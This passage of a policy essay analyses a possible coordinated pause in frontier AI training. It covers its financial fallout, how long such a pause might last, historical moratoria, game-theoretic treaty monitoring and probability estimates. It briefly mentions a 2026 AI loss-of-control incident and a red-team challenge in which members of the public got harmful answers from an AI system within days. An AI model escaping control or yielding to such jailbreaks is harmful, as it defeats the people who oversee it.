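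Chip makers and smaller cloud companies have fewer options. Nvidia earns most of its money from new chips, so it would lose sales if its customers made better use of their old ones instead of buying more. CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company, borrows at 14% to 17% and gets 70% of its revenue from two customers, according to PREA, an association of property investors. If either customer cut back, CoreWeave could quickly have trouble paying its debts.

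Anthropic's TPU deal shows how losses could spread from a developer to its suppliers and lenders. A company created for the deal borrows from investors, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, Broadcom, which supplies the TPU systems, could take over the lease or have the chips sold. Broadcom would then cover any remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Investors holding the other $4.5 billion have no such guarantee and get their money back last, so they receive 8.5% interest. They are the most exposed to a coordinated halt, because other developers might not want to buy the chips either.

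Utilities can lose money on power lines and plants they build for data centers, or pass the cost on to other customers. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the extra power infrastructure for a 200-megawatt site at about $400 million, so a one-gigawatt site might need $2 billion. Local governments could lose tax revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, relies heavily on a tax on the computers inside data centers, and that revenue would shrink if owners stopped replacing old chips. But many towns don't want data centers, so local politicians could either support or oppose a halt.

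### How investors reacted in 2026

Chip stocks fell on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei and his rivals endorsed slower progress. Roytburg reports that Nvidia fell more than 3% that morning, while Intel, AMD and Marvell fell 5% to 6%. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, rose between 1.4% and almost 2%. This fits Luria's argument that a slowdown would hurt sellers of equipment more than buyers.

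The overall fall was small. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, closed down 0.48%, and its technology sector fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Rising oil prices and expectations of higher interest rates also pushed shares down that day. Investors may not have taken the promises seriously. Luria said the developers had not announced a moratorium on training, and another analyst, Dan Ives, expected Meta and other developers to use the time to catch up. A real halt could therefore cause a much larger fall.

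Technology shares fell much further in early November, in their sharpest selloff in a year, after voters in many states backed limits on data centers in the midterm elections. Some potential investors then pressed Anthropic to accept less than the $1.5 trillion valuation under discussion and doubted that it could sell shares that month, according to Reuters' *AI backlash could threaten Anthropic IPO timing, potential investors say* (2026). They also worried about its slower growth and need for capital, so their reaction is weak evidence of how they would respond to a training pause.

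### Would a stock-market listing make a pause harder?

The leading developers are at different stages of going public. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects OpenAI to follow in 2027. Anthropic had approval to list on Nasdaq by 17 November. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a plan to sell about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

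Investors often punish companies that give up growth, but Anthropic's shareholders would have little power to end a pause. A company owned by its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose most of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its public mission against shareholders' profits.

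Anthropic has already disclosed a delay to pretraining in its prospectus and warned investors that safety measures could slow revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). This was probably the delay that Amodei announced later in November. Investors who bought shares knowing about it would have less reason to complain about another short delay, but a falling share price could still make it harder to raise money and keep staff.

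### Would a halt cause a recession?

Politicians would probably hear that a halt would wreck the economy. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) uses a US Federal Reserve model to estimate how much the boom matters to the economy. Spending on data centers and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, but he estimates that the buildout has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Most of the equipment is imported, so buying it adds little to American output. Stock-market gains also make people more willing to spend, which brings the boom's total effect on GDP to about 0.6%.

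If both booms ended, the model predicts that growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, well short of a recession. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks the boom matters more, and told Columbia Business School that without data centers "we'd basically be in a recession right now". Furman's estimate is the better guide because it subtracts imports and allows for the Federal Reserve's response. However, it comes from a single model, and a financial panic could do more damage than the model predicts.

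A halt to frontier training would also leave many data centers in use, so its direct effect on GDP would probably be smaller than the loss of both booms. That effect could grow if the industry does. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that investment will average about 3.6% of GDP a year between 2025 and 2032, with more of the money coming from outside lenders. A halt in 2030 could therefore threaten many more lenders and pension funds than one in 2027.

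## How long would a halt last?

A halt by the United States alone would probably last less than a year, because Chinese developers could take the lead within that time. If China joined, a halt could last several years, but it would become harder to sustain as both countries gained chips. Proposed halts range from six months to permanent, and there are only a few loosely similar historical cases to compare them with.

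### What the proposed lengths are based on

| Proposal | Length | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 pause letter | At least six months | A fixed term |
| Amodei's slowdown by democracies | A delay of 6 to 12 months at most | The lead over China |
| Sanders and Casar's pause on advanced AI | Until a new agency has written its rules | A condition the government controls |
| Finke's recommended agreement | Five years, with a possible two more | A fixed term, then safety conditions |
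| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 | A fixed term |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Possibly decades | Scientific agreement that superintelligence is safe to build |
| Sanders and Casar's ban on superintelligence | Permanent | None |

A fixed term is easy to check, but researchers may not have finished the safety work when the term ends. The Future of Life Institute acknowledged this about the six-month pause proposed in its letter. Plan A's pause would be longer and start much later. As the economist Li Gan summarises the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040.

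Ending a halt only when a safety condition is met avoids an arbitrary date, but nobody knows when researchers will meet it. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project wants many years. Lifland doubts that researchers will know with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI within a year or two, even if AI speeds up their work.

A restriction can last much longer than the delay it causes. Amodei has proposed a law that would make developers wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. The rule could stay in force for decades. But in the AI Futures Project's model, even if the rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

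### Amodei's limit

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which he says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If democracies slowed down by more than that, he fears, Chinese developers would run the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if no disaster followed, China could use its lead to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

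The limit applies to lost progress, so a slowdown can last longer than a halt. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and China keeps a steady pace. A full stop would use up the lead in one year, half speed in two years, and three-quarters speed in four. In each case the United States gives up 12 months of progress.

Amodei has also suggested keeping most of the lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined a two-year American lead and proposed spending six months of it on safety. A quarter of a 6- to 12-month lead would be about six weeks to three months, and Anthropic's own pretraining delay was at the bottom of that range.

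Even the whole lead would barely reach the lower end of the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for, so by his own figures democracies probably can't gain enough time without China. Betz (2026) reported on 7 December, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a verifiable global pause that included China. A week earlier, Amodei had called a pause infeasible and undesirable. The lead would not limit a global pause in the same way, because China would stop too.

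Bauschard objects that a lead in AI isn't a single quantity. An American company might have the best model for mathematics while China has more AI in its factories, and a small advantage on a benchmark may not be enough to win a war. If Bauschard is right, the United States could fall slightly behind on some tests without immediate danger, and a halt could outlast Amodei's limit. But a president would have to accept news reports that China had taken the lead.

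*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the more important American advantage is computing power, about nine times China's. A leading American developer has roughly 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models.

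By Parrack's figures, if the United States ended a halt six months behind China and then advanced 1.9 times as fast, it would catch up in just under seven months. This estimate is optimistic, because China would start with better models and could use them to speed up its own research. Parrack also defends slower research rather than a complete stop, and warns that China could erase much of the American lead by stealing models or methods. Still, Amodei's limit is less absolute than it sounds, because the United States might be able to recover after falling behind.

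### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than expected

In Gan's model, published in November 2026, the follower slows down as it catches up to a halted leader, because it has less left to learn.

A simplified version, in which the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, shows the effect. Suppose the follower is 100 points behind. Each month it gains 3.4 points from its own research and closes 13.3% of the remaining gap by learning from the leader. At first it gains a total of 16.7 points a month, so the leader appears to be six months ahead.

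If the leader stops, the follower doesn't catch up in six months. By then it is still 31 points behind and gaining only about 7.5 points a month. It needs 12 months in all. The general formula is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*,

where *δ* is the share of the gap that the follower closes each month by learning, and *u* is the ratio of learning to its own research when the leader stops. Here *u* is 13.3 ÷ 3.4, or 3.9, and ln(4.9) ÷ 0.133 is 12 months.

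The model assumes the 12-month catch-up time. Gan took both that figure and the six-month lead from the AI Futures Project, then chose the speed of learning to fit them. With the same catch-up time, the follower would have to get 94% of its initial progress from the leader if the lead were four months, and 58% if it were eight. Nobody has measured this share for China.

A leader can slow down without stopping and still stay ahead as long as it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. In Gan's example, the leader can do this with less than 1% of its compute, compared with 50% at full speed. But the gap narrows, so the leader would have much less time to respond if the follower sped up.

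### Why a joint halt gets harder to keep

If both countries stop, the gap between their models stays the same. But Gan assumes that installed compute keeps doubling every six months, which doubles research speed every year. A secret programme that starts later in the halt therefore has more chips and catches up faster.

Gan then treats the agreement as a prisoner's dilemma in which monitoring costs money. A mutual halt is worth 2.5 to each country and a race is worth 1. Cheating is worth 3.2 unless inspectors expose it in time, in which case the countries return to a race. With these payoffs, cheating is no better than complying once the chance of timely exposure reaches about 32%.

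The less time inspectors have, the better they must be at detecting cheating each month. Better monitoring costs more, and a halt is worth only 1.5 more to a country than a race. At the price Gan assumes, detecting cheating at a rate of 5.6% a month would cost the full 1.5.

| Months into the halt | Time a secret programme needs to catch up (months) | Detection rate needed per month | Would both countries pay for it? |
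| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% | No |

The highest rate of monitoring that both countries would pay for is enough only if a secret programme needs at least 6.9 months to catch up. The catch-up time falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9 of the halt. After that, each country would rather race than pay for the monitoring needed.

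The result depends heavily on Gan's assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would cooperate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart after an alarm | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
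| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Cooperation never starts |

Gan had no evidence for the values governments place on survival and control, and called the date a conditional boundary, not an estimate of how long a treaty would last. Gan also assumed that a temporary lead is decisive. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start and the leader waits the full 36 months, but the leader still reaches the final stage of AI development first. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains little by cheating.

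The assumption about compute may be too pessimistic, since a halt might lead companies to buy fewer chips, and a treaty could limit production. On the other hand, Gan assumes that complying countries do no capability research. If publicly available methods kept improving during the halt, anyone cheating could use them too, and the time to respond would shrink faster.

The warning is therefore more useful than Gan's figure of 18.9 months. Two countries could honour a halt for a year and still become less secure, without either training a better model. Plan A's five-year pause is more than three times as long as Gan's figure, so its members would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

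### Who would decide when it ends?

Governments could also end a halt on purpose. In a July 2026 analysis, Finke examined the exit terms of agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons, climate change and the ozone layer. None of the agreements specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Their exit terms mainly covered what happens when a country wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal.

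An AI agreement could end in stages. For example, an agreement that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP could raise the limit to 10²⁵ if developers meet an agreed safety condition, and later perhaps to 10²⁶. Once the limit is higher than anyone's largest run, the agreement no longer restricts training. At each stage, governments could study the new models before raising the limit again. They would also have to account for better training methods when setting each new limit.

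Finke compares several conditions for raising or ending a limit.

| Condition | Who would judge it | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A set date arrives | The members, who vote on whether to extend | Developers can prepare to race as soon as it passes |
| Safety work has advanced enough | A council of experts appointed by the members | Governments may weigh the risks differently from the experts |
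| AI has caused no serious incidents | The members, using records of damage | Someone could stage an incident to prolong the halt |
| A shared international AI project exists | The members | A country whose participation is essential could block the exit |
| Extraordinary events threaten a member | That member alone | Other members may dispute its reasons |

Finke considers progress in safety the most accurate condition, but it is hard to turn into a test. In one example, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful answers, and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test could have raised its limit too early.

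Finke recommends five years of restrictions, during which a new organisation would write the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The members would have to approve them, so the organisation could not prolong the halt by itself. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the halt by two years or end it. A country that wanted to resume could therefore reject every proposed condition and refuse the extension.

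A member could also leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke chose four months because that is about how long the fastest frontier data center took to build. If a country outside the agreement began building one, members would have time to restart before it overtook them.

The clause makes the five-year term much less secure, because a frightened government could resume training within months. Finke would leave the clause out if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. With both the United States and China in the agreement, the next competitor might need a couple of years to catch up, so a longer notice period would probably be safe.

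### Three earlier moratoria

Scientists and governments have stopped dangerous work before. These three cases lasted from seven months to just over three years.

| Moratorium | Length | What stopped | What ended it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, July 1974 to February 1975 | 7 months | Certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms | Scientists agreed on safety rules |
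| Nuclear testing, November 1958 to September 1961 | 34 months | Test explosions by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US gain-of-function funding, October 2014 to December 2017 | 38 months | Federal money for some experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | The government set up a new review process |

The recombinant DNA moratorium was voluntary. A group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. At a conference at Asilomar, California, scientists then agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk. The scientists had little revenue to lose, since Genentech, a pioneer of the biotechnology industry, wasn't founded until 1976.

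The nuclear moratorium is the closest comparison for a halt by the United States and China. It involved rival powers and had no inspectors, yet it lasted almost three years. However, the participating countries kept designing and building weapons, and France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and set off dozens of explosions within about two months. It must have prepared many of them during the moratorium, much like the secret programme in Gan's model.

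The US government could enforce the three-year gain-of-function pause by withholding money. The pause stopped only about 20 projects at first, and officials later let around half of them continue. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could keep working. A halt to frontier training would affect far more people and money, so the length of the gain-of-function pause is weak evidence of how long companies would accept such a halt.

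Three cases allow only a very rough estimate of how long a halt would last. They lasted 79 months in total and all three ended, which works out to a risk of ending of about 3.8% a month. If every halt had the same constant monthly risk and these three were a random sample, the 95% range for that risk would be about 0.8% to 9%, and the chance of a halt lasting two years could be anywhere from 11% to 83%. But they aren't a random sample, because people remember them for being unusual. Only the nuclear moratorium collapsed, while new safety rules or reviews replaced the other two.

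### What an 8% monthly risk would mean

Suppose a halt has an 8% chance of collapsing each month, a figure chosen only for illustration. Its chance of lasting *n* months is then 0.92ⁿ, so 61% of such halts would last six months, 37% a year and 14% two years. Half would collapse within a little over eight months.

In practice, the risk would not stay at 8%. It could rise as countries outside the halt caught up, chips accumulated, and companies and lenders pressed for training to resume. It could also fall once inspectors gained experience and each government saw the other comply.

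Even if each halt's risk of collapse stayed constant, the average risk among surviving halts would fall over time because the weakest would collapse first. If half of all halts had a 14% monthly risk and the other half had a 2% risk, the average would start at 8%. After a year, most of the surviving halts would be from the safer group, and the average would be about 4%.

| Monthly risk of collapse | Reach six months | Reach one year | Reach two years |
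| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 8% | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| Starts at 4% and rises by half a point each month | 72% | 43% | 8% |
| 2% for half of halts, 14% for the rest | 65% | 47% | 32% |

All three patterns give fairly similar odds for the first six months, but by two years the highest is about four times the lowest. A halt that survived its first year could therefore be either more secure than before or close to collapse, depending on why it had survived. Reliable inspections would be a good sign, but a halt that had held only because China was still behind could end as soon as China caught up.

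The risk of a halt ending would also jump at predictable times. A new American president takes office in January 2029 and could reverse a predecessor's order on the first day. A vote on renewing an agreement would be another such time, and developers would have months to prepare for it.

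## How do forecasters weigh a pause against continued scaling?

Most forecasters of advanced AI give headline dates for how soon a milestone could arrive if nobody deliberately slowed development. The chance of a halt has to be estimated separately, and one way is to multiply the chances of the necessary steps. With the invented inputs below, this gives a 2.4% chance that the United States and China both halt for six months within three years. A chance that small hardly changes the average forecast date, although a halt would matter a great deal if it happened.

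### How published forecasts treat a pause

The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts assuming no pause. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they had "previously not been very clear" about this. Their supplementary material implied that their forecasts allowed for government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They now forecast what will happen if development goes "as fast as is technically feasible", which they think is more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns are.

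Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". They also called for an industry-wide pause. The two positions are consistent, because a warning about what happens without a pause can be correct even if it persuades people to pause. But if developers slow down substantially, nobody will be able to check the 2027 forecast.

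Which slowdowns count as substantial also matters. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay sets progress back by only two or three days, so it presumably isn't substantial. If Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait while AI took over research, Lifland expects the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

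Other forecasters attach similar conditions. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggests a median of early 2028 for superintelligence "without any slowdown interventions". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and adds that "these timelines become longer" if companies or governments paced or paused development.

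Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, assumes that recent growth will continue "unless there is some obvious reason to prevent this". The largest models of 2030 would then use 1,000 times the training compute of the largest in 2025. The report's executive summary lists tight regulation among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend but gives it no probability. At the growth rate Epoch AI uses, four- to fivefold a year, a one-year freeze on training compute would reduce the increase by 2030 from 1,000-fold to between 200- and 250-fold.

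Metaculus usually asks when something will happen, so forecasters have to account for the chance of a pause, and readers can't see how much this changed their forecasts. In one pair of conditional forecasts on Metaculus, fifteen people expected artificial general intelligence in May 2030 if three leading developers jointly committed to constrain capabilities before 2026, and in April 2028 if they did not. No such commitment came, so Metaculus annulled the first forecast. The 25-month gap may not be due to the commitment alone. If companies are more likely to commit when AI is advancing alarmingly fast, the gap understates how long the commitment would delay artificial general intelligence.

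Some forecasters widen the late end of their range. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander estimates how long AI will take to spread through the economy once it matches people, and attributes much of the chance that this takes more than three years to regulation. A forecaster could treat a training halt the same way. But forecasters also widen their ranges for other reasons. Halstead, for example, cut the AI Futures Project model's chance of automated coding by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80% to account for unknown factors, in a forecast that excludes deliberate slowdowns.

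Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the "race" ending of *AI 2027* first, then added a "slowdown" ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Their later scenario, *AI 2040*, contains Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". However, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that the team put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%.

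Participants in the 2023 Metaculus workshop also wrote a pause scenario, in which terrorists use a model to blackmail politicians in several countries and the outcry leads to a treaty banning training runs above about 10²⁸ FLOP. China joins to keep its access to chips. In the scenario, China is at least five years behind, but in December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best public American models. Such details show what a halt might depend on. They can also make the scenario more convincing even though they make it less likely, since all of them must come true.

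### Building an estimate from conditional steps

Suppose a forecaster wants the chance that, within the next three years, a serious incident leads the United States to halt frontier training, China joins, and the joint halt lasts at least six months. The forecaster's invented inputs are a 40% chance of a serious trigger, a 30% chance of an American halt given a trigger, a 40% chance that China joins given an American halt, and a 50% chance that the joint halt lasts six months. The result is

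0.40 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.024, or 2.4%.

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone. The low and high values are also invented.

| Step | Input | Result if 10 points higher | Low and high input | Result for low and high | Result if certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious trigger | 40% | 3.0% | 20% and 80% | 1.2% and 4.8% | 6.0% |
| US halt, given a trigger | 30% | 3.2% | 5% and 60% | 0.4% and 4.8% | 8.0% |
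| China joins, given a US halt | 40% | 3.0% | 10% and 70% | 0.6% and 4.2% | 6.0% |
| Lasts six months, given a joint halt | 50% | 2.9% | 25% and 75% | 1.2% and 3.6% | 4.8% |

Doubling any input doubles the result, but adding ten percentage points raises the result most when added to the lowest input, which here is the American decision. That input also has the widest range. The 30% estimate matches the workshop's forecast for American compute restrictions after a moderate catastrophe, but one could defend 5% given how little Washington did after the incidents of 2026.

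Raising any one step to 100% still leaves the total at 8% or less, so a forecaster who thinks a joint halt is more likely than that has to be more optimistic about at least two steps. The four high inputs give 25% and the four low ones give 0.025%, a thousandfold difference between inputs that reasonable people might choose.

### Why each step must be conditional

The 40% for China is the chance that China halts if a serious incident has already led the United States to stop. In this chain, the overall chance that China halts in the next three years is only 4.8%, because an American halt is unlikely.

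Multiplying the overall chances of the four events (40%, 12%, 4.8% and 2.4%) would be a mistake because it counts the same doubts repeatedly. The result would be about 0.006%, which is more than 400 times too low.

The estimate for each step also has to account for everything before it, including how severe the trigger was. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the worst incident is fairly mild and a 10% chance that it is severe, and that the United States would halt after 15% of mild triggers and 75% of severe ones. The overall chance of an American halt is still 12%, but severe incidents make up a quarter of triggers and lead to five-eighths of American halts.

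If China would join 20% of halts that follow a mild trigger and 52% of those that follow a severe one, its chance of joining an actual halt is 40%, the figure used in the chain. A forecaster who pictured a typical trigger instead would estimate 28%, which would lower the final answer from 2.4% to 1.7%.

### Halts that the chain leaves out

An American halt would still count as a coordinated pause if China never joined. The chain gives a 12% chance of an American halt of any length and a 60% chance that China then stays out, so the chance that the United States halts alone is 7.2%. Such a halt would probably slow China too, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier*.

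A halt could also start without an incident. If the chance of an American halt is 5% when no serious trigger occurs, and the probabilities of the later steps stay the same, that adds 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.6 percentage points, and brings the total to 3.0%.

Companies might also start a pause without government involvement. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one developer stop capability research on its own terms, move staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. A common alternative is to ask each company to promise to pause if the others do. Irving doubts that this is easier, because each company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals. In the absence of a major incident, Jurkovic considers the most promising routes to be voluntary action by companies and a California law or executive order, neither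 of which is included in the chain.

The chain doesn't account for several incidents giving Washington several chances to act, or for an incident so near the end of the three years that too little time remains for a six-month halt. It also leaves out slowdowns. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that companies could delay the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid self-improvement, by a year without stopping training if capabilities research were capped at 15% of their compute from January 2027.

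### From a probability to an expected delay

The expected delay is the chance of a halt multiplied by the months of progress it removes. A 5% chance of a halt that removes 12 months of progress delays the average forecast date by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 months. If half the usual progress continues through better methods or secret work, the halt removes only six months of progress, and the expected delay falls to 0.3 months.

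| Case | Chance | Progress removed | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12-month halt, no leakage | 5% | 12 months | 18 days |
| 12-month halt, 50% leakage | 5% | 6 months | 9 days |
| Six-month halt from the chain, 50% leakage | 2.4% | 3 months | 2 days |
| Joint commitment in the Metaculus pair, at the 0.5% odds of November 2025 | 0.5% | 25 months | 4 days |
| Plan A, at its authors' lowest odds | 5% | 10 years | 6 months |
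| Plan A, at its authors' highest odds | 20% | 10 years | 2 years |

The 18-day delay is an average of two cases: a 95% chance of no halt and a 5% chance of a halt lasting a full year. Someone planning safety research or a data center should prepare for each case separately, because researchers get an extra year only if the halt happens.

In most of these cases, leaving a pause out of a forecast makes little difference to the average, but Plan A is the exception. The odds it gives imply that a realistic average date for superintelligence is six months to two years later than the published one, assuming "something like" Plan A would cause as long a delay as Plan A itself. But those odds date from July 2026, before the Plan A team moved its forecast to 2027, and an earlier arrival leaves less time for a deal.

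A halt that collapses may also delay AI progress by less than its full length. Kokotajlo told the podcast that if a deal broke down, companies could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. A 5% chance of a 12-month halt gives an average delay of 0.6 months, but that would fall to 0.4 if a burst of progress afterward recovered four months. Kokotajlo wants governments to agree in advance that if a deal fails, they will destroy the data centers built after it was made.

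### The case for low odds

The case for low odds of a pause rests mainly on competition, money and distrust. A developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to a rival. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that even a safety-minded company adds to the competitive pressure. Anthropic wants to lead the industry by example, but staying at the frontier gives its rivals another reason to hurry. Lenders and chip makers also need the AI boom to continue.

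Distrust between the United States and China may be the hardest problem to fix quickly. Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they still agree the United States should stop antagonizing China if it will need a global treaty. But the US government tightened its export controls in November.

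The events of 2026 also support low odds of a coordinated pause. There was a frightening loss of control, four rival leaders publicly called for slower progress, and Trump and Xi then met twice. If these events did not produce a pause, the remaining obstacles must be large.

### The case for higher odds

The leaders who refused to pause in 2023 now say that progress is too fast, and two of their companies have given up some training time. Restraint can also spread through hiring. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may just say what Anthropic wants to hear. A company also gives up far less by copying a safety practice than by copying a training halt.

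Faster progress gives people more reason to act. After METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. More capable agents can also cause worse incidents, which would make an incident that triggers a pause more likely.

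But faster progress leaves less time to arrange a halt. According to Patel, Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that AI will surpass any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20%. If only the next year matters, and a trigger is equally likely at any time, the 40% chance of a trigger over three years becomes 16%, and the chain's result falls from 2.4% to 0.9%. To offset that drop, faster progress would have to raise the chance of a trigger in that one year to 40%, or make governments much more willing to respond.

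### What each side should count against itself

People who expect a halt should lower their estimate after each serious incident that does not cause one. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that the American government would halt training after a serious incident, because they think it equally likely that the government would do so after half of such incidents or after a tenth. One serious incident without a halt should lower the estimate to 24%, and a second should lower it to 19%.

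They could answer that the Hugging Face incident wasn't serious enough. Jurkovic ties federal action to an incident about ten times as severe. That standard is fair, but incidents that severe are rarer, so anyone who adopts it has to lower their estimate of the chance of a trigger. A forecaster must use the same definition of a trigger when estimating how often triggers occur and when explaining why nothing followed an incident. These forecasters should also consider that OpenAI's suspensions were short and that no binding commitment followed the leaders' statements in September.

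The suspensions themselves are evidence against expecting no halt, because a strong version of the argument from competition implies that no leading developer would stop first. OpenAI did so twice. Anthropic then delayed a run without being forced to by a security incident, and three rivals reportedly stopped some cryptography research at the government's request. In 2023 the workshop participants gave Altman and Hassabis only about a 25% chance each of publicly opposing an AI race by 2025. Both endorsed slower progress in September 2026, so the participants may have been right about the deadline but too doubtful that the two would move in that direction. Superforecasters' low odds also warrant caution, because this group underestimated AI progress the most.

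The companies' new willingness to slow down mainly raises the chance of a halt without a trigger, which adds only 0.6 percentage points to the example estimate. The events of 2026 give much less reason to raise the probabilities assigned to the two largest uncertainties, which are what Washington would do after a disaster and whether Beijing would follow.
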